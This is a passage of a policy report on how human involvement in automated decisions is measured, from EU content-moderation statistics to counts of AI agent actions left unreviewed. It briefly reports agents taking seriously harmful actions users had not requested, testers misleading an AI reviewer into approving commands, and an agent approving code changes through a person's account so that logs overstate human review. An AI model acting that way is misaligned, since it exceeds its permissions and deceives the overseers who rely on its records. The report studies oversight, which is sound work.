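Own-initiative measures based on a platform's terms should appear in both the report and the database. Trujillo and colleagues compared the automated share of these measures in the two places. A significance test is little use here, because with millions of records even a trivial difference is statistically significant. They used Cohen's h, which measures how large the difference between two proportions is:

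h = |2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)|

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, written as numbers between 0 and 1. The value of h ranges from 0, when the shares are equal, to π (about 3.14), when one is 0% and the other 100%. The formula gives more weight to differences near the ends of the scale, so 1% against 5% gives 0.25, while 50% against 54% gives 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The two readings in the worked example, 60% and 85%, give 0.57.

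For YouTube's advertisements, which Google reports separately, h was 1.5, which could mean 100% in one source and 54% in the other. The database contained 49.0 million measures and the report 48.3 million, so missing records cannot explain the gap. YouTube seems to have classified many of the same decisions differently in the two places.

Trujillo and colleagues also found very large gaps at Pinterest, LinkedIn and YouTube's main service, where the reports showed more automation than the database records. Some of the gap at LinkedIn and YouTube may come from decisions that appear only in the reports, which contain far more measures than the database does. The gaps at Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat were relatively small.

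The comparison was lenient in counting partially automated decisions in the database as automated. Facebook's gap is small because of this choice. Facebook marked no decisions in the database as fully automated, so a strict comparison would have shown 0% there and a substantial share in its report.

The same choice should have narrowed Pinterest's gap, yet that gap was the largest of all, probably because the comparison also required software to have found the content, which Pinterest almost never declares. If so, the measured gap depends partly on how one combines detection and decision.

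Trujillo and colleagues suspect that the two sets of figures come from separate teams or systems that interpret the rules differently. They call for explicit definitions of solely automated, partially automated and non-automated moderation. Nothing in their data shows that a platform mislabelled decisions on purpose. But a platform might have legal reasons to be careful about labelling an individual decision "fully automated", because EU data protection law attaches consequences to decisions that software takes alone.

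### Human supervision of complaints

The automation fields record what a provider declares about human involvement, but they do not test whether that involvement had any effect. Two other EU rules come closer to such a test. One is Article 20 of the DSA, which lets users challenge moderation decisions through a platform's internal complaints system. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from taking them "solely on the basis of automated means".

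The DSA's human-in-the-loop requirement seems to mean that a person must look at every complaint. Griffin and Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that people have to review the complaint-handling system as a whole, and not necessarily each complaint. They cite Recital 58, an explanatory passage in the DSA, which says such systems must be "subject to human review where automated means are used".

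Griffin and Stallman's practical argument is about scale. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. If users contested only 1% of those removals, its staff would face almost 12 million complaints a quarter. Overworked moderators tend to defer to software, so making them check more cases may mainly produce more rubber-stamping. Griffin and Stallman would rather have well-trained experts examine representative samples and use the findings to correct the software. They would keep individual human review for the most serious measures, such as closing an account.

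The practical argument is stronger than the textual one. Article 20(6) applies the words "not solely" to decisions, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot replace it. If software rejects a complaint and no person sees it, most readers would call that decision solely automated, even if an expert checks a sample of such decisions every month. Griffin and Stallman concede that individual review could seem the most natural interpretation.

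The template's complaints section has no row for the number of complaints decided by software, so it does not show which interpretation platforms follow. The DSA requires human involvement in handling complaints, but it requires platforms to report the number of automated decisions only for their original decisions, which they are generally free to automate.

### Meaningful intervention and the SCHUFA judgment

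The second rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract, for which human intervention is one of the safeguards.

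The GDPR and the DSA can apply to the same moderation decision. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, notes in its guidelines on the two laws that detecting and removing illegal content may involve processing personal data (EDPB 2025). Closing a trader's account could well affect the trader enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, though hiding a single comment probably would not.

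A decision with meaningful human intervention is not solely automated, according to *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a document on how to apply Article 22. An employee's click does not automatically count as meaningful intervention. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), recommends looking at the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. For example, a moderator with only a few seconds for each post may have the authority to overrule the software but lack the capacity to do so.

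The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, similarly defines human oversight as requiring at least one person to actively monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene (EDPS, 2025). The report containing this definition is not legally binding, as Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes, but the definition is more precise than anything in the DSA's automation fields.

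The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A consumer who was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score asked the agency to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase the data. SCHUFA argued that it had decided nothing, since the lender was free to use the score as it wished.

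The court rejected this argument. According to the National Law Review, producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The court considered how much weight the score carried in the outcome, and the presence of a later decision-maker did not settle the question. It left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

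The judgment concerned two separate companies, so it does not directly decide how to treat a moderator and software within one platform. Its reasoning is still useful for the 250 removals in the worked example. If moderators read each post and sometimes reject the software's proposal, 60% is the right figure for removals without human review. If they approve everything within seconds, their intervention is hard to call meaningful and software effectively decided 85%, though the platform's records could look identical in both cases.

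| Rule | Decisions covered | Human involvement | Public figure on automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA template and database | Moderation measures and, in the template, notices | The provider declares it, without a definition | Required |
| DSA Article 20(6) | Decisions on users' complaints | Supervision by qualified staff, with no decisions by automated means alone | Not required |
| GDPR Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Must be meaningful, or the decision counts as solely automated | Not required |

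The rules that produce public statistics contain no test of human involvement. The most developed test comes from a rule that produces no such statistics, and it would be difficult to apply at the scale of the Transparency Database, because nobody can assess a moderator's diligence separately for hundreds of millions of decisions. A platform could more easily publish the median time that moderators spend on a case and how often they reject the software's proposal. These numbers would not prove that review is meaningful, but a median of two seconds and a rejection rate near zero would be a reason to doubt it.

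### How the fields would apply to an agent

The DSA's distinction between detecting and deciding does not transfer directly to AI agents. Moderation begins with finding a post, while an agent's work usually begins when a person gives it a task, and the agent then chooses its own steps. If a rule for agents copied the section 4 heading and classified actions only by how a case began, an agent that someone had told to tidy a mailbox would report no solely automated actions, even if it deleted 5,000 emails that nobody checked. Classifying actions only by who chose each step would make almost everything an agent does count as automated, including actions that a person approved one by one.

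The database's separate fields are therefore a better starting point than the template's single word "solely". A record could show who started the task, who chose the action and whether a person reviewed it, with a definition for each value. The totals should include every group, so that readers do not have to calculate the middle group by subtraction. Pinterest's records show why one approval that covers many actions needs its own value. A user who lets an agent send any email, for example, has made one decision, however many emails the agent sends.

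Article 22 would cover only some of what agents do. Rejecting a job applicant may significantly affect a person, but most tool calls do not. SCHUFA is most relevant where one company's agent makes a recommendation and another company's employee acts on it. The employee's company might report a human decision and the agent's provider might report advice, so neither would count an automated decision. A reporting rule would have to specify which company reports the case and how heavily the employee may rely on the agent before the decision counts as the agent's.

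## Counting what AI agents do without human review

Anyone who wants to publish the share of AI agent activity that no person reviewed must first decide what to count. A moderation decision is a single event in which a platform either restricts a post or leaves it alone. An agent's work, however, is a chain of actions, and a person may check every action, a few of them, only the final result, or nothing.

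### Five possible units

| Unit | What it is | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | One use of a tool | Software logs it automatically | Opening a file counts as much as making a payment |
| Turn | Everything the agent does between starting work and stopping | Shows how long the agent works unattended | Says little about what the agent did in that time |
| Session | One continuous piece of work, usually with several turns | Easy for users to understand | Sessions vary enormously in length |
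| Task | A job with a goal, such as fixing a bug | Closest to what the user wants | Logs do not mark where a task begins and ends |
| Consequential action | A tool call with serious or lasting effects | Concentrates on possible harm | Needs an agreed definition |

The amount of reviewed activity a report shows depends on whether it counts sessions or actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, sometimes over 100. If a user checks only the end result, that check could count as a review of one session or of about 40 actions.

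A report that gives only an average, such as the median, can also miss changes in the most autonomous work. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, a length that had barely changed in months. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Tasks are harder to count than turns or sessions, because one task may take several sessions and one session may contain several tasks. The study of 400,000 sessions used a model to read each transcript and work out what the session was for. The model also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Counting decisions is a good way to describe who does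 what, but it would be a weak basis for a legal duty, because two models could list different decisions for the same session.

Consequential actions are the most useful unit to count for anyone worried about harm, and agents are increasingly able to take them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents. Tools that change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The other tools only read or analyse data. Stein estimated use from downloads, so these figures do not show how often agents called each tool.

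Researchers have not agreed on what makes an action consequential. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for describing agents at banks and similar firms, proposes twelve classes of action, ordered mainly by how easily someone can reverse them. Reading data ranks lowest, while moving funds and filing reports with regulators are classed as irreversible. The draft classes a message to a customer as "hard to reverse", but Anthropic's February study uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. If two companies' agents each sent a million such emails, one company could report a million irreversible actions and the other none.

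Reversibility also misses some harms. An agent that reads a patient's medical records has changed nothing, but nobody can undo the loss of privacy. Hsu and colleagues therefore rate the sensitivity of the data separately. Stein rates tools by the stakes of the occupation they support, so a tool for trading securities ranks above one for testing software.

### One session with three different answers

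Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to deal with a backlog of late orders. The agent makes 200 tool calls, and the owner approves 20 of them one at a time. Another 100 read order records, which a standing rule lets the agent do without asking. The last 80 go through automatic approval, which the owner has switched on for everything else.

Four of the 200 calls are irreversible. One is a refund, which the owner approves, and the other three are emails to customers, which go out automatically. At the end, the owner reads the agent's account of what it did.

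| Unit | Reviewed | Total | Reviewed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Irreversible action | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Session | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All three percentages are correct. Counting by turn would not resolve the ambiguity either. If the session had five turns of 40 calls each, the 20 approvals could all fall in one turn or be spread across all five, so the share of turns with an approval could be from 20% to 100%.

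The 10% figure makes the owner look more careless than they were, because half of the calls only read order records. The 100% figure is more misleading. Reading the result may be a real review of the calls the owner can still undo, but it comes too late for the three emails, which the customers have already received.

The choice of unit has an even larger effect on totals for a whole company. Suppose a person approves all ten tool calls in each of nine short sessions, while an agent makes 910 calls in one long session with nobody checking. A person reviewed 90% of the sessions but only 9% of the calls. A company that wanted to look careful would report sessions, and its figure would stay at 90% even if the long session became ten times longer.

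### What Anthropic measured in February 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* comes closest so far to a public count of agent activity broken down by human involvement. Its first part uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, the service through which other firms build on Anthropic's models. Claude read each call in context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and judged whether the agent had safeguards, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could reverse the action.

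Anthropic found that 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

In this sample, the 0.8% of tool calls counted as irreversible still amounts to about 8,000 calls. The study's headline figures cover human involvement and irreversibility separately, so a reader cannot tell how many of those 8,000 calls involved a person. That number would be the equivalent of the 25% in the shop owner's session and probably the most useful figure of all.

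A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

Claude also scored each call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 and 7.7. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated. Most actions were low-risk, and nearly half were in software engineering.

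The second part of the study follows users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation fits both trends, but so do other explanations the study mentions. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption rate of 9% also leaves 91% of turns uninterrupted, and users may or may not have been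 watching during those turns.

Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and sought approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. A report that counted only approvals and interruptions would therefore leave out many of the times a person directed the work.

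### How far the February figures can be trusted

Claude assigned the labels, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data to check them. Staff validated the method by other means and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages reads text written by people, although no human is directing it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound.

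If at most 73% of calls showed human involvement in the API, then at least 27% showed none. Customers may have reviewed some of those calls later, which Anthropic can't see. The model's errors make the 73% figure too high and the unseen reviews make it too low, so it is not an upper bound on all human review.

A footnote somewhat confusingly calls 80% the upper bound on calls with direct human oversight. That figure includes safeguards such as restricted permissions, which can work without any person, so 73% is the better figure to quote.

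Anthropic sampled individual API calls rather than sessions or customers, so long jobs with many repeated steps carried more weight than short ones. The sample covered only one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and it included security tests that Anthropic could not separate from real use.

If a regulator asked for the same study every six months, most of these limits would remain. But it could ask providers to keep the method the same, so that at least the direction of change would be informative. It could also ask them to have people check a sample of the labels where customers had agreed to this.

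### What newer measurements show

The measurements published since February count different things, but several raise doubts about whether approval means that someone reviewed the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement published in August and updated in October, gives the most striking figures. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the whole plans it presented. People apparently think about plans but approve prompts with little thought, although most prompts probably concerned safe commands that users were right to approve.

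Many users had also turned off some or all of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without a prompt, and Anthropic says many of these rules are broad enough to permit practically any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

To find out how much protection the prompts gave, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check by an AI model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so 110 went through.

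The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users may do better, since the testers were working in a test environment and had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it wanted users to accept the new default. Even so, the setting alone would not easily explain a gap this large.

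Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The AI check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In the February study, full automatic approval meant that nobody looked at an action before it happened. Since August, an action that goes ahead without a prompt may have passed an AI check. A series of figures from February to December under one label would therefore combine actions that nothing had checked with actions that an AI had checked.

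OpenAI has made a similar change in its programming agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates it with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work without asking. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Instead, a second AI agent reviewed them, approving 713 and rejecting seven. After four of the rejections, Codex found a safer way to proceed, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

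| OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions | Manual approval | AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the sandbox, no approval needed | 9,280 | 9,280 |
| Reviewed by another AI | 0 | 720 |
| Stopped for a person | 720 | 3 |
| Share that stopped for a person | 7.2% | 0.03% |

Even under manual approval, a person would have seen fewer than one action in thirteen. The developers of Cursor, a coding tool, likewise write that only a small share of its agent's actions reach their AI reviewer, because sandboxing and lists of permitted commands cover many of the rest. In products like these, the largest group of actions consists of those that software settings allow in advance.

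Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers misled the reviewing agent into approving commands. The agent does not see what happens inside the sandbox, and it is not meant to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. An AI check therefore offers a different kind of protection from human review and has different weaknesses, even where it catches more.

Evidence on later review comes mainly from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A programmer or agent there proposes a change through a pull request, which others can examine before the project accepts it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61%. Of the reviewed requests, 59% were reviewed only by AI, 10% only by people and 31% by both. People therefore reviewed about 16% of all the requests.

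A comparison in the same study makes it less clear that this finding shows a collapse of oversight. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's. The kind of review differed, though, and people's requests were about three times as likely to be reviewed by humans alone. More than a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed test. The rest included remarks as brief as "thanks". Duma and colleagues warn that such records are hard to interpret as signs of human oversight.

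Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covered a smaller set of 230 agent pull requests that projects accepted in May and June 2026, and found no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. With so few pull requests per agent, these differences may reflect which projects use which agent more than the agents themselves.

An approval recorded under a person's account may have come from an AI agent. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined 263 changes that a financial technology startup accepted into its main code in October 2026. All of them had the required approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 (27%), the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's own account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, with nothing to show whether a person or an agent had made the decision.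 A report based on such records would overstate human review even if everyone involved had been honest.

Companies' willingness to let AI agents act without human review can fall as well as rise. In an August 2026 survey for the news site VentureBeat, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. In July the figure was 75% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Because the question combined current practice with plans, the answers cannot replace a count of what agents did.

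### The categories a report would need

The DSA's database classifies decisions as fully, partially or not automated, and almost everything in the shop owner's session would be "partially automated". Writers on agents make finer distinctions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common patterns of oversight: approval before an action, review after it, and escalation to a person when the software detects a risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval at checkpoints, live monitoring, review in batches and AI-assisted oversight. Adding standing rules and actions that nobody checked gives six categories.

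| Category | What it would cover | What records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Approved beforehand | A person allowed this particular action | That someone clicked, but not whether they read anything |
| Permitted by rule | A standing setting allowed the action | The rule, if the log identifies it |
| Monitored live | A person watched and could have stopped the agent | Interruptions, but not attentive watching |
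| Reviewed afterwards | A person examined the action or its result while they could still reverse it | Reviews in the same system, but not those elsewhere |
| Checked by another AI | A separate model allowed the action | The model's verdict |
| Never reviewed | No person or AI examined the action, and no rule specifically allowed it | Only what remains after counting the other five |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead classifies autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. These roles are better suited to describing a product than to counting an agent's actions, because a user's role can differ from one call to the next. The shop owner, for example, was an approver for 20 calls and at most an observer for the other 180.

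The six categories overlap. A rule may allow an action that another AI then checks and a person reads about the next day. If a reporting form copied the DSA template's ban on double counting, the provider would have to choose one category, and it would probably choose the most flattering. The form could avoid this by asking two separate questions. The first is what allowed the action to go ahead: a person, a rule, another AI or nothing. The second is whether a person watched it happen or examined it later. Each action would have one answer to the first question, so the figures would add up.

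On the first question, 20 calls in the shop owner's session count as allowed by a person and 100 as allowed by a rule. How the other 80 count depends on the product. They might count as checked by another AI in a product like the current Claude Code, but they would count as allowed without any check in a product with all checks switched off.

The second question is harder. If the agent's final summary was detailed enough for the owner to spot and reverse mistakes, only the three emails went without human review, or 1.5% of all calls. If the agent reported only that the backlog was gone, 180 calls went without review, or 90%. A reporting rule would need to specify how much a person must see for checking the result to count as reviewing the steps.

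A strict count of what agents do without human review would include actions that a rule allowed or another AI checked, unless a person also watched or examined them. Counting these separately from actions with no check at all is still worthwhile, because letting an agent read order records under a rule carries very different risks from letting it act without any control.

### What the logs can already supply

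Agent products record part of this information. According to Anthropic's documentation, companies can have Claude Code log the source of every permission decision. The log distinguishes a one-time yes, a yes with "don't ask again", a refusal, a dismissed prompt, a decision by the company's own script and a decision by the settings (labeled "config"). Identifiers link each tool call to its instruction and session, so companies can use the same log to count by call, instruction or session.

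The "config" label is too broad for a public report. It covers standing rules, the company's policies, automatic approval and tools that are always safe, without showing which one applied. In the shop owner's session, the log would label 20 calls as approvals by the user and the other 180 as "config". It would not distinguish the 100 calls made under a deliberate rule from the 80 automatic ones.

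The count also depends on how someone runs the agent. Suppose a user allows file edits for the rest of a session and the agent makes 50 of them. In an ordinary interactive session, the log attributes approval of the first edit to the user and of the next 49 to "config". If a developer runs the same agent through Anthropic's software kit, the log attributes all 50 approvals to the user. The same click would count as one human approval in the first case and 50 in the second.

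OpenAI's Codex makes a coarser distinction. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), a practitioner's guide by Daniel Vaughan, describes a log field that records only whether a decision came from the settings or the user. Two companies could therefore follow the same reporting rule and still produce figures that can't be compared, as the platforms did with "solely automated".

The gaps seem fixable. Recent logs from Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products, have separate fields for the permission mode and the result of the AI check. Adding a field for which rule allowed an action would be a similar change. It is harder to record whether a person watched the agent work or reviewed its actions later, because this often happens outside the agent's software and leaves no record that the software could export.

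### Would reporting approvals encourage empty ones?

Anthropic concluded from its February study that it was too early to mandate particular forms of human involvement. It argued that a law requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic prefers to ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters. The Singapore Consensus similarly considers approval of each action impossible as agents carry out longer chains of work, and recommends matching human decisions to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

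Anthropic opposes mandatory approvals, and it has a commercial interest in doing so because it sells agents and benefits when people use them with fewer interruptions. But the evidence since February has strengthened its case. If a law had forced the 1,053 testers to approve every command, they would have stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

The argument is about what companies must do, and a reporting duty would leave them free to supervise agents however they liked. But publishing an approval rate would give them an incentive to add prompts, which might limit that freedom in practice. The shop owner's provider could raise its approval rate from 10% to 60% by dropping the standing rule and asking about each of those 100 calls. The owner would then have six times as many prompts to answer, most of them about reading order records. If the owner behaved like the testers, they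 would be less likely to notice a dangerous request by the end.

Publishing an approval rate would also make companies look worse for changes that may improve safety. At OpenAI, the share of actions that stopped to wait for a person fell from 7.2% to 0.03% when AI review replaced manual approval. The agent's permissions did not widen, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the system "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Readers who saw only the approval rate would conclude that OpenAI had almost abandoned oversight. If they saw all six categories, they could tell that another AI now made the decisions and ask how good it was.

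These are good reasons not to publish an approval rate by itself, but much weaker reasons to publish nothing. The public knows that people approve 97% of prompts and reject 39% of plans because Anthropic chose to release those figures, which are among the best evidence that people can approve actions without really reviewing them. Companies whose users click through prompts just as quickly have little reason to publish their own figures voluntarily.

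A report could reveal empty approvals by including figures on their quality. Hsu and colleagues propose this for financial firms. Their draft counts an agent as having human approval for every important action only if the log shows that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject its proposals. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the draft assigns the agent a higher level of autonomy even if its settings require approval, so a company could not gain anything by adding prompts that nobody reads.

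As with moderators, the time spent on a review and the rate of rejections can raise doubts about whether the review was meaningful but cannot prove that it was. Hsu and colleagues also suggest occasionally planting incorrect proposals, intercepting them before they take effect, and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Of these measures, only this one directly tests whether people notice mistakes. It would take up users' time, and a provider that wrote its own tests could make them easy. Companies' results would be comparable only if their tests were about equally hard.

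Another approach is to examine whether people could intervene, which is closer to Anthropic's own criterion. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposed scoring the code that runs an agent for its possible impact and the oversight it allows, without counting what the agent does in use. A company could not improve its score by showing more prompts. An inspector could see from the code whether a stop button exists, but not whether anybody was there to press it while the agent was running.

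The incentive to produce empty approvals would probably be weakest if reports concentrated on irreversible actions. These were 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample, so a provider could ask a person about each one without prompting users too often. It could report how many fell into each of the six categories and use samples to estimate the figures for other actions. Providers would then have an incentive to define irreversible actions narrowly, because one that classed emails to customers as reversible could leave them out of the count.

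## Reporting how often automated decisions are wrong

Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA requires providers to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of the automated tools they use in moderation, because a count of automated decisions doesn't show how many were wrong. Article 42(2)(c) requires very large platforms to report these indicators separately for each of the EU's 24 official languages.

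The DSA does not name any particular indicator, so companies at first chose their own. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, used a different measure for almost every service. Google reported a precision of about 99% for spam detection on Search and an accuracy of 88% for Maps. For Google Play, it reported that it had reversed fewer than 1% of automated actions on apps after an appeal. For YouTube, it estimated the share of views that went to videos that broke the platform's rules. Readers could not tell from these figures which service's software made the most mistakes.

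### Accuracy, precision and recall

The standard template requires three common machine-learning measures. Each compares the software's decision on an item with the correct one, which gives four possible results.

| | Item breaks the rules | Item follows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software acts | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Software leaves it alone | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

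Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. Precision is the share of items the software acted on that broke the rules, so low precision means many users lose posts they should have kept. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software caught, so low recall means it missed most of them. A platform can often raise precision, while lowering recall, by setting a higher confidence threshold for the software to act.

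The European Commission requires providers to use separate rows for each moderation system, such as each classifier (a program that sorts content into categories). Providers may add rows for text, images, audio and video. They must also describe the data behind the figures, how they calculated the figures and, where possible, how error rates differ between demographic or other groups. Reporting the accuracy of human reviewers is optional, so readers may have nothing to compare the software's accuracy with.

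The instructions are flawed because they call for all three measures "for automatically removed content". If a platform tested only items that its software had removed, there would be no false negatives or true negatives, so accuracy would equal precision and recall would always be 100%. To measure recall properly, a platform has to search for violations among the posts its software did not remove, and the instructions do not specify where or how to search.

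### What the platforms reported for late 2025

Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures from the first standardised reports. The last column of the table is a calculation from those figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | About 1% at most |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | About 2% at most |
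| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | Roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | Roughly 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | No possible value |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | Roughly 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | Roughly 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | Roughly 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | Roughly 59% |

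If the three measures describe the same set of items, they also determine how many of those items broke the rules:

Share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall/precision − 2 × recall)

The platforms seem to have tested their software on very different material. The results imply that about 1% of the items in YouTube's test of user content broke the rules, which is plausible for a sample of everything people upload. The same figure for TikTok is 96%, which is too high for such a sample, so TikTok may have tested mainly items that its systems had already flagged. It is much harder to tell which posts break the rules when they all look suspicious, so TikTok's lower accuracy does not show that its software is worse than YouTube's.

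Snapchat's figures cannot all come from one tool tested on one set of items. Its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 0.89, but Snapchat reported 0.84. It may have averaged several classifiers or combined different tests. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the first version in April 2026, and the figures in the table could come from either version.

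Facebook's accuracy of 1.0000 must be rounded, because its software missed 48% of the violations. Accuracy can still round to 1 if violations are rare enough.

One platform's figures can be just as hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) announced an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and the template figure for the second half was 91.8%. A change in method seems a more likely explanation than a tenfold rise in the error rate in six months.

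### What YouTube's figures would mean

If YouTube's three figures for user content all describe the same million items, an accuracy of 0.9892 means the software was wrong about 10,800 of them. Since recall is close to zero, nearly all these mistakes are violations it missed. The few others are items it acted on wrongly, and we can calculate their number from the precision figure.

| | Breaks the rules | Follows the rules | Total |
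|---|---|---|---|
| Software acts | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Software leaves it alone | 10,798 | 989,183 | 999,981 |
| Total | 10,814 | 989,186 | 1,000,000 |

The software would have caught 16 of about 10,800 violations and still been right 98.92% of the time. A program that never removed anything would get the same score, because it would be right about all 989,186 harmless items.

These counts are reconstructed from the published ratios, and there is good reason to doubt that they describe what YouTube's software does. Trujillo and colleagues note that YouTube entered ranges instead of single values in this part of the template, so 0.0015 is at best a summary of a range. Google also stated in its report for the first half of 2025 that automated systems detect "the overwhelming majority of violative content", which cannot be true if they catch 16 of 10,800 violations.

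YouTube may have entered a different statistic in the field for recall. Google's earlier report gives YouTube's violative view rate instead of recall. This rate is the estimated share of views that go to videos breaking the rules, and YouTube calculates it by having reviewers judge the videos in a sample of views. The rate for the second quarter of 2025 was 0.14% to 0.15%, or 0.0014 to 0.0015 in the format the template requires.

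This explanation is a guess based on the matching numbers. If it is right, the reconstruction provides no information about YouTube's software, and readers have to interpret the figure the opposite way, because a low violative view rate is good while a low recall is bad.

### Accuracy in smaller languages

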